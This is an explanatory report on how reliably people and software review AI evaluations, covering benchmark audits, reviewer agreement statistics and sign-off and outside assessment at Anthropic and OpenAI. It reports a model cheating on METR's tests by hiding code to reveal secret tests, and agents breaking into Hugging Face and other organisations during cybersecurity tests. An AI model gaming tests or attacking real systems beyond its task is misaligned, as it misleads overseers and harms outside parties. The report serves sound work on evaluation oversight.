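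The main drawback is that people still have to read everything. A team that asks its reviewer to judge all 1,000 transcripts first gives up the 123 hours that the loose filter would have saved. It also has to check the tool's alerts. In the example, the tool would flag about 50 transcripts that the reviewer had passed, and about four of those would be defective. If each false alarm takes an hour to resolve, catching each extra defect takes about 12 hours, compared with 57 for a second human reader whose misses are independent. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses half of the correct alerts, the figure rises to about 25 hours, still less than half the time a second reader would take.

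When a result could decide a release and one person can read all the transcripts in time, judging first seems worth the effort. When there are millions of transcripts, the team has to let software filter them, and reviewers can judge first only on the ones it selects.

A company could test whether it matters if reviewers see its tool's marks before or after judging a transcript. It would plant defects in the transcripts and make sure that the tool misses some of them. Reviewers would see the marks before reading a random half of the transcripts. For the rest, they would see the marks only after recording a verdict. If they caught more of the unmarked defects when they judged first, judging first would have reduced automation bias, and the company could weigh that gain against the extra hours.

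## What have repeated human reviews of AI evaluations found?

Since 2024, several organisations have had people review the same AI evaluations more than once, which provides some direct evidence alongside the studies of inspectors, nurses and radiologists. Most of this evidence concerns benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that many companies use to compare models. The best-documented case is a set of coding problems that OpenAI also used as a safety evaluation.

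### Three developers per problem

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, uses real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a bug report and the project's code, and has to write a patch that fixes the bug. The benchmark then runs hidden tests to check the patch. Programmers wrote these tests to check one specific fix, so the tests may reject other fixes that work just as well.

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well models could act on their own, and worried that unfair tests made the models look weaker than they were. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the benchmark's problems. Each developer had first passed a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers separately graded every problem from 0 to 3 on whether its description left out something essential, and again on whether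 its tests would reject valid solutions. A grade of 2 or 3 meant the problem was unfit for use.

OpenAI kept the worst of the three grades, so one developer could remove a problem even if the other two thought it was fine. This is the most cautious way to combine three grades, and it removed 68.3% of the problems. OpenAI admitted that some of these were probably sound. It chose 500 of the remaining problems for a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, was confident that only 5% to 10% of them were flawed, mainly because three people had checked each one.

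### The same problems in 2026

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, covering 138 of the 500 problems. OpenAI chose these because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flag. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation of the fix. In 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the problem description, and the other 7 had various faults.

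In one problem, for example, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description. A model that wrote a working fix but gave its function a different name would fail.

OpenAI looked only at problems that a model often failed, and unfair tests make models fail, so the 59.4% is not the miss rate of a triple review. Suppose that 100 of 500 problems are flawed, and that a model fails 80% of the flawed ones and 15% of the sound ones. It would fail 140 problems, and 57% of those would be flawed, compared with 20% of the whole set.

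But the audit does imply that at least 82 of the 500 problems (16.4%) were flawed, which is well above Epoch's estimate. The true number is probably higher, since the audit did not cover 362 of the problems.

The two audits together also give a minimum miss rate, if both defined a flaw in roughly the same way. The developers removed about 1,160 problems in 2024. Even if all of them were flawed, three developers together missed at least 82 of 1,242 flawed problems, or 6.6%. If only half were, they missed at least 12%. Three reviewers who each independently miss 25% of defects would together miss 1.6%, and to miss 6.6% they would each have to miss about 40%. So either the developers were individually much worse than the industrial average or they tended to miss the same flaws, and both are plausible.

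Because OpenAI kept the worst grade, no developer can have given any of the 82 problems a 2 or a 3. Some developers may have missed the flaw, while others may have noticed it and graded it 1, for a minor issue. Stricter grading instructions would help only the second group. OpenAI released the individual grades, so anyone with a list of the 82 problems could work out how many developers were in each group.

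Better models had also made the flaws easier to find. In August 2024, the best systems solved only about 20% of the original benchmark, so a failure was weak evidence that a test was flawed. By 2026, a problem that a strong model kept failing was worth rechecking.

However, a reviewer who reads only failed runs will miss defects that help a model pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and some of the answers had been in its training data. In one problem, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

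### SWE-Bench Pro and the tasks nobody reviewed

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Later the same year, it withdrew that recommendation because an audit found that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken.

| Stage of the audit | Tasks | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated filter flagged | 286 | 39.1% |
| AI agents and a researcher judged broken | 200 | 27.4% |
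| Engineers judged broken | 249 | 34.1% |
| Filter passed, with no further review | 445 | 60.9% |

Two separate reviews covered the 286 flagged tasks. In the first, AI agents examined each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a real gap in the instructions from one that a competent programmer could fill. A researcher then read the agents' summaries and made the final judgement. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task and saw the pipeline's analysis only after forming a first view. Disagreements and doubtful cases went to further review.

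The engineers judged 49 more tasks broken than the agents and the researcher did. Part of the reason may be that the researcher worked from summaries and could hardly add faults the agents had left out. The largest difference was in tests that check too little, which are easy to miss because a half-finished patch still passes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (roughly 69 tasks), and the agents in 4.1% (roughly 30).

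OpenAI also reports that the two reviews overlapped in 74% of cases. This means that when the agents named a type of fault, the engineers named it too about three quarters of the time, not that the two reviews agreed on 74% of the tasks. The overlap may have been larger because the engineers had seen the pipeline's analysis, or because they were more likely to pick several types of fault for one task.

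The estimate of 30% assumes that the 445 tasks the filter passed are all sound. If the filter caught 95% of broken tasks, about 13 of the 445 are broken. If it caught 80%, about 62 are broken, and the share of broken tasks in the benchmark is closer to 43%. OpenAI could have narrowed this range by having the engineers review a random sample of 100 unflagged tasks.

### Random samples and second looks

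*SALUS* (2026) audited BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn ordinary questions into database queries. The researchers manually reviewed a random sample of 200 of its 1,534 development tasks and found errors in 68 (34%). Because no filter was used to select the tasks, the result can be generalized to the full development set, where the true share is probably between 28% and 41%.

The sample also gives a rough miss rate for the team that maintains BIRD. The team had reviewed the benchmark's tasks manually and published corrections in November 2025. The corrections changed 21 of the 68 faulty tasks and left the other 47 unchanged. If the team had looked at all 68, it missed 69% of the errors (plausible range 57% to 79%), far more than the 20% to 30% typical of industrial inspection. But the team may have examined only some of the tasks, and it may not agree that all 47 are wrong.

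A second review can also be falsely reassuring. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, each reviewed by expert mathematicians before Epoch AI used it. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, reported that a second review of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after a thorough human review, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

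Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the details.

| | Corrected | Removed | Problems left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 12 | 7 | 43 |

If the 2024 reviewers had reviewed the same problems, their second review would have found about one in eight of the errors. The comparison is not exact, because the benchmark grew after 2024 and the two reviews may have distinguished errors from minor flaws differently. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain unless the second reviewers missed many errors. One likely reason is that they could be convinced by a long but wrong solution, while a model that solves the problem from scratch and gets a different answer gives people a specific point to check.

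Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical, and reports that models' rankings stayed similar while all their scores rose. The old version was therefore still mostly adequate for choosing the best model, but it could have seriously misled a company checking whether a model had reached a safety threshold. If each error made the correct answer count as wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would have scored only 58% on the old version and missed a threshold of 60%.

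Physicists have found a similar problem in physics benchmarks. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had faculty members and graduate researchers audit six benchmarks. For four of them, the auditors focused on questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. In the three benchmarks that draw on existing exercises and exams, they traced 148 of 152 apparent failures to the question, the reference answer or the grader, and the other four to the model. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

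These auditors disagreed fairly often. Of the 196 questions that had two reviews, the reviews agreed on 71.4%, and a third review settled the other 56. For one benchmark, the auditors derived their own answers without access to the official ones. This method is slow, but it is as close to an independent check as anything in this field, because a wrong official answer can't influence auditors who haven't seen it.

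The corrected scores may be somewhat too high, for the same reason that OpenAI's 59.4% is. If the model happened to match a wrong reference answer, the question would have looked fine and stayed in the evaluation.

### Patches that pass the tests

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes enter a software project. The four reviewed 296 patches written by AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and said whether they would accept each one. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

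The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR used this rate as its measure of how noisy the maintainers' decisions were, and divided the models' acceptance rates by it. If the maintainers would accept 34% of a model's patches, for instance, METR counts that as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

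So the tests overstated how useful the patches were. Reviewers rejected some patches because they broke other code or failed to fix the fault, and others only because they were badly written. METR also points out that programmers normally get comments and a chance to revise, but the models did not.

The 68% comes from maintainers who repeated a decision that their own projects had already made. They rejected about one in three of the patches that had previously been accepted. This overstates how unreliable they are, since a project's standards change and the maintainers lacked the automated checks they normally use. They also thought that around 85% of these patches were at least four fifths of the way to being acceptable, so many of the reversals were close calls. With 47 patches, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 80%. If it were 80%, the models' adjusted scores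 would fall by 15%.

In METR's study, the maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, from 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's second audit, which found unfair tests in at least 16% of problems. A patch that fails an unfair test can also be a bad patch, and a sample of 27 problems can't rule out a true rate as high as 19%.

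### Three answers from the same transcripts

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in this way. In some runs, it hid code in a trial submission to reveal the contents of the secret tests. In another task, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR treated these runs (METR, 2026).

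| How METR counts a run with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Two reviewers could agree about every transcript and still report results more than twenty times apart if they scored cheating differently. Adding another reviewer would not resolve the difference, because it depends on what the score is meant to measure. Counting cheating as failure underrates the model if it could have done the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

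METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond others of its time.

Careful reading still matters because the figure also depends on how many cheating runs the reviewers detect. When only a few runs on the longest tasks affect the figure so much, reading those transcripts a second time is probably more useful than rereading all the rest.

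### When 90% agreement means nothing

When defects are rare, how often reviewers agree can show almost nothing about how reliable they are, though organisations often report it as evidence of reliability. If Alice and Bob review the same 100 transcripts and each flag five, they can agree on 90 of them without flagging any of the same ones.

| | Bob flags | Bob passes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice flags | 0 | 5 |
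| Alice passes | 5 | 90 |

The two reviewers agree on 90% of the transcripts, but they both passed every one of those transcripts, so they do not agree on any defect.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this by asking how much they would agree if each of them flagged transcripts at random:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If Alice and Bob each flagged 5% of transcripts at random, both would flag a given transcript 0.25% of the time (0.05²) and both would pass it 90.25% of the time (0.95²), so they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance. Their observed agreement was 90%, which gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so Alice and Bob agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

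In a related study of scientific peer review, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from AI models. The work took 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. When two scientists judged whether the same criticism by a human reviewer was correct, they agreed 84.7% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.12.

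If both scientists were equally strict, those two numbers imply that each called about 10 criticisms in 100 incorrect, and that they agreed on only about 2 of those. Chance alone would have given them about 1. The scientists therefore rarely identified the same bad criticisms, even though two reviewers looking for defects are supposed to find the same ones.

The journals' reviewers didn't find the same problems either. A second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points the first had raised about the same paper. Reviewers choose what to mention, so this figure doesn't measure how many problems the second reviewer missed, but it suggests that a second reader of a long and complicated document usually has something new to contribute. AI reviewers repeated one another much more. When Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired criticisms by different reviewers of the same paper, 21.0% of the pairs from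 two AI reviewers overlapped, compared with 3.1% of the pairs from two people. A panel of several AI models may therefore add less than the same number of people.

Final verdicts can vary nearly as much as individual criticisms. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

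### Why a low kappa can mislead too

A low kappa does not prove that the reviewers are bad. In the table, two reviewers from the running example each catch 75% of defects and wrongly flag 5% of sound transcripts, and their errors are independent. Only the number of defective transcripts changes.

| Defective transcripts (of 1,000) | Agreement | Kappa | Share of one reviewer's flags that the other shares |
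|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 0.16 | 21% |
| 500 | 77% | 0.51 | 71% |

The reviewers are equally good in both rows. When defects are rare, most of their flags are false alarms, and different reviewers raise different ones, so kappa is low. The same effect could explain some of the scientists' poor result.

A kappa from one batch of material therefore can't be applied to another. Publishing all four counts, as in the table for Alice and Bob, is more useful because readers can calculate kappa and other measures of agreement from them. No measure of agreement reveals what both reviewers missed, so the team still needs planted defects.

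### Agreement about what AI systems did

Few published studies report how well people agree when they review AI behaviour for safety problems. One is *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests models for undesirable behaviour towards users. In each of three pairs, both annotators judged whether 30 responses broke a particular rule. The paired annotators agreed on 88.9% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.76, which is much better agreement than the scientists reached.

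However, the figures imply that the annotators found a violation in either about a third or about two thirds of the responses. They also judged only one response against one rule at a time. A reviewer who searches long transcripts for any of a dozen defects, when 2% of the transcripts are defective, has a much harder job.

Experts can also agree well about longer records. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) examined the reasoning of AI agents that search for information and reported a kappa of 0.81 between human annotators. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts labelled the steps in agents' scientific reasoning and agreed 92.6% of the time. That study also gives a "prevalence-adjusted" kappa of 0.853, but this adds no evidence because it is just twice the agreement rate minus one. By the same formula, Alice and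 Bob would score 0.80.

Untrained reviewers do much worse. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers rated 900 AI assistant responses, with about five ratings per response. Agreement between one worker and the average of the others was only 0.32 on a scale similar to kappa. OpenAI's o3 had higher agreement with the workers' average, at 0.58. When the researchers reviewed disagreements between o3 and the workers, they tended to side with o3.

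Training can make reviewers agree more without necessarily making them more accurate. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, refined their scoring guide for AI-written software until human annotators agreed closely. Two people scored each piece of work independently, then a third read their scores and reasons, examined the work and set the final score. Because the third person reviewed everything, not only disagreements as a screening arbitrator does, they could correct a mistake both scorers had made. But someone who sees two matching scores with reasons could easily assume there are no mistakes left to find.

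### Scanners with different blind spots

The choice of software for a first pass also matters. Mohl and colleagues found that their scanners' agreement with human graders varied greatly by type of defect and by the AI model running the scanner. Nearly all the scanners did better than chance. The exception was the scanner for failed tools running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could hardly tell defective transcripts from sound ones. The same instructions worked with another model, so a team that had tested only one model could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the method.

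*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a similar experience with safety evaluations, using a scanner that looks for cases where a model's written reasoning does not match its final answer. The researchers tried three AI models as the judge and reported that the choice had important consequences. They then used a single judge for every system they tested so that the results would be on the same scale. This makes comparisons fairer, but if the judge misses some kind of mismatch, it will miss it in every system.

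Running two scanners is one way to reduce that risk, but their results then have to be combined, just as two people's verdicts do. Mohl and colleagues tried two rules for combining the scanners' severity grades, where a grade of 2 or more counts as a flag. One rule takes the higher grade, so either scanner can flag a transcript. The other averages the grades and rounds down, so a 2 and a 1 do not produce a flag, but a 3 and a 1 do. The first rule catches more defects, while the second gives human reviewers fewer false alarms and still lets one scanner raise a serious concern alone.

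## Who signs off AI safety results, and how independent are they?

Someone senior eventually approves a written conclusion, however the team combines its reviewers' flags. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the final approvers rely mainly on reports prepared by their own staff. Signing makes them accountable for the decision, but it doesn't provide a second check unless someone re-examines the evidence first.

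### Approval inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly available at the time and some internal ones, and describes the test results, the safeguards and the company's reasons for accepting the remaining risk. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues then comment on weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks some trusted outsiders to do the same. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for development and release.

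The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint some of Anthropic's directors, learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve a report only when Anthropic's case relies heavily on arguing that its models add little to the risk that other companies already create.

The colleagues' comments come closest to a second inspection. They are a primed check, because the draft already contains the conclusion, and the procedure doesn't include rereading transcripts or recomputing scores. Anthropic also shares the unredacted final report with at least 200 employees, who can report breaches of the policy anonymously. One of them may well spot a faulty argument, but none is assigned to look for one, and the monitoring experiments suggest that people check less when others share the task.

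The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about models, interprets the policy where it is unclear, and receives reports that the company has broken it. Because this gives one person a lot of authority, staff can instead send these reports to an executive outside the officer's team, and a board member also receives any complaint about the officer.

People can also sign a report that admits a weakness. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) describes a review of the policy's first year. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or counting the best of several attempts, and such omissions tend to lower scores. The internal report had disclosed the gaps, and Anthropic thought it unlikely that the evaluations had greatly underestimated the model's abilities.

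According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. These rules date from 2025, before OpenAI began rewriting the framework that contains them.

| Reviewer | Main evidence | What the review adds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic colleagues | Draft Risk Report | A primed second look at the reasoning |
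| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Report and comments | Approval |
| Anthropic's board and trust | Report, comments and decision | Usually notification only |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Compiled test results | A review of the summary, with the option of deeper tests |
| OpenAI's leadership | The group's recommendation | Approval |

None of these steps requires anyone to recheck the raw records. Staff may recheck them while preparing the results, but an outsider can't tell from the signatures whether they did.

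### When Anthropic needs an outside reviewer

Anthropic has to obtain a full external review of a report only if two conditions hold. First, Anthropic must judge that the model in the report either could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Second, the public version must leave out so much that readers can't judge the conclusion for themselves.

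Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an external review, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. This is probably the stronger protection, because it doesn't depend on how capable Anthropic thinks its own model is.

Anthropic has strict rules on who may review. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and with the ways such tests can mislead. Their organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers themselves cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also excludes teams that depend entirely on business from AI companies like itself. These rules should make reviewers more willing to report a problem. They do less to help reviewers find one, because reviewers receive only the Risk Report, almost unredacted, and some answers to their questions. A reviewer with only a report could not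 have discovered the fault in Liu's airline grader.

The review also comes late. Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, which normally receive it after the executives have approved it. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment, so their findings may arrive five weeks after the decision. The review therefore can't serve as a sign-off on that decision, though it can improve the next one. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing external reviews before the board and the trust examine the report.

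The reviewers can publish their disagreements, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they leave out confidential details. This gives Anthropic a reason to be more careful with the report, even if the review comes too late to stop anything. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

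### How much outside assessors can see

Other outside assessors test the model themselves. What they can find depends on how much of it they can access, what the company tells them and how long they have. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use |
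|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send queries and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | See some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | See all internal data and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A release decision that depends on the result |

More access should reduce both misses and false alarms. For example, an assessor who can read a model's written reasoning has a better chance of telling a model that can't do a task from one that refuses to. Companies worry that assessors could leak secrets or work out a model's design from its internal data, and company staff have to supervise the assessors. Charnock and colleagues think that precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, could address most of these problems. They classify access into levels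 but don't give a measured miss rate for each.

Assessors tend to have days rather than weeks to evaluate a model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the British government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone who spends ten minutes on each transcript can read 240 in five eight-hour days, with no time left to design, run or repair a test.

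The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, gives three reasons why its members use outside assessors: to confirm a company's own results, to test the same claim by different methods, and to supply expertise or staff it lacks. Outside assessors who only fill a gap in expertise are still carrying out a first inspection.

Confirming a result can mean rerunning the tests, reviewing their design, or checking whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. Only rerunning the tests is likely to expose a mistake in how the company carried them out. The Forum says assessors more often rerun only the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Assessors are less likely to examine a score far below the threshold, although a broken grader can produce one.

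Different methods offer the best chance of finding what the company's own reviewers missed, as Shryane's mixed pairs did. OpenAI gave outside teams early versions of GPT-5, and they used their own methods to test how well it could deceive people, work alone for long periods and attack computer systems. But the Forum also notes that the field has no technical standards for such tests. When an outside team and the company get different results, it can therefore be hard to tell whether one of them made a mistake or they measured different things.

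### Do the results support the conclusions?

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and thinks they often fail to justify their conclusions from their results. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the other, yet OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached the High level and did not explain why. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge, with no human scores for comparison. Neither company said what results would have changed its conclusion, a gap that Reed and colleagues also found.

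The post also argues that companies underestimate their models by testing them badly. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had measured 0.51 for the same model. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a similar kind of test and later about 0.72, after it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. A second reader of the transcripts would probably have confirmed the lower figure, because there may have been nothing wrong with any single run. The question was whether one attempt fairly measures what a determined user could achieve.

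Stein-Perlman admits picking the worst examples of testing, which involve models from 2025 and earlier. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable to METR's. One reader replied that companies are right to set high thresholds because good scores exaggerate a model's usefulness, since the tests don't require the long memory or continuous learning that real work does. That may be true, but the companies should have made this argument in their reports.

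Anthropic has to explain the reasoning behind each conclusion in its newer Risk Reports, which in principle answers part of the complaint. In February 2026 the company said it was getting harder to be confident that its models were below its threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement had become more subjective than it would like. It responded by writing separate reports on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. A second opinion is valuable for such a subjective judgement, but only if the second reviewer forms it before reading the first.

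### Three investigators and 70,000 messages

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before any internal review at OpenAI had identified the cause. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

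OpenAI and the non-profits METR and Redwood Research published their findings in August. Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) gives the same figures for all three, with about 700 of some 1,200 agents taking part in the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than at stealing the answers.

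The agreement on numbers suggests that the counting was accurate, but it is weaker evidence that the counts are complete. The outside investigators worked at OpenAI and presumably relied on its records, so every report would omit anything missing from those records. The conclusion about motive depends much more on judgement, so a second opinion is more useful there than on the numbers.

The investigators also had little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and one researcher from another organisation spent six days on site over three visits. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Reading them at one a minute would take about 1,170 hours, while three people working eight-hour days have 144 hours in six days.

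They therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Mother Jones is not a neutral source, since its parent company has sued OpenAI, but these admissions come from the investigators. They had no stake in protecting OpenAI, but they had to rely on agents they didn't fully trust and had little time to check the agents' work.

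### Who should have noticed the open connection?

The three Anthropic break-ins described earlier involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The open internet connection therefore remained in place while tests were prepared for several models.

OpenAI describes a very similar accident in a test involving Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. The models had instructions to attack a fictional target and treated the test environment as offline. The environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and the target happened to share its name with a real website, which a model then broke into.

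This would have been hard to catch with most of the usual reviews. A reviewer of the test's design would have read that the environment was closed, as it should have been. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a review of methods can't find errors that appear only when a test runs. Someone reading the transcripts would have seen the model attacking the target it had been given. Rerunning the test in the same environment could have led to another break-in and a similar score. An executive reading the final report would have had even less information.

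The connection test suggested earlier could have caught the mistake if someone had run it before the evaluation began. It doesn't require an outside organisation, but whoever runs it should not rely on the builder's description. When a contractor builds the environment and an AI company supplies the model, the two also have to agree who will run the test, or each may assume the other has done it.

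After its transcript review found the incidents, Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A transcript review can't prevent the first accident of this kind, but it can limit how often similar accidents recur.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

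After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the evaluators would have "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Relation to OpenAI's own review |
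|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | New tests, plus a second look at existing records |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A second inspection of raw records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | A second inspection of the evaluations |
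| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly help for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's assessment comes closest to an independent review of the evidence. METR can examine the training transcripts, model versions saved during training and OpenAI's monitoring records, and it decides what to look for. However, OpenAI has limited the work to a single training run and acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader assessment.

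Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo had already worked with the company to test training methods meant to prevent models from scheming. That experience should help the team know where to look, but it also gives them less of an outsider's perspective. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a six-week visit, and a longer one may follow in 2027.

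Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, which seems right, because someone who knows that a grader has been unreliable can save an assessor weeks of work.

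OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It may also have legitimate reasons to protect trade secrets. But a company that chooses which employees an assessor may question has some control over what the assessor finds.

The publishing rules are better than the access rules. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but it can't ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Transluce, by contrast, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

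Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also questions Goodfire's independence, citing a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but the main readers of its work will be the OpenAI researchers it is helping, so the work looks more like extra expertise than an independent review.

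A larger gap is that the four assessments don't give a second reviewer to the results of OpenAI's tests for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, which help decide whether a model counts as High or Critical. OpenAI's principles for outside audits, published in September and summarised by the Russian technology site iXBT in *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026), included audits of these tests. The first assessments instead concentrate on alignment and safeguards, and may reveal a great deal about how OpenAI's models behave.

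### What companies must do and what they have promised

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with its AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but the code leaves open what counts as appropriate. It mentions best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes, which Charnock and colleagues match to their three levels of access. On that reading, a company could meet the lowest standard by letting evaluators send queries and read the answers. The evaluators could then test the model themselves, but they could not check the company's own scores.

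Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which is binding, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the company's written account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Writing the procedure down makes it easier to hold the company to it, but doesn't ensure that a second reviewer checks the results.

The White House accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, calls for independence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its new assessments support its commitments under the accord, which include independent assessments of its safety controls.

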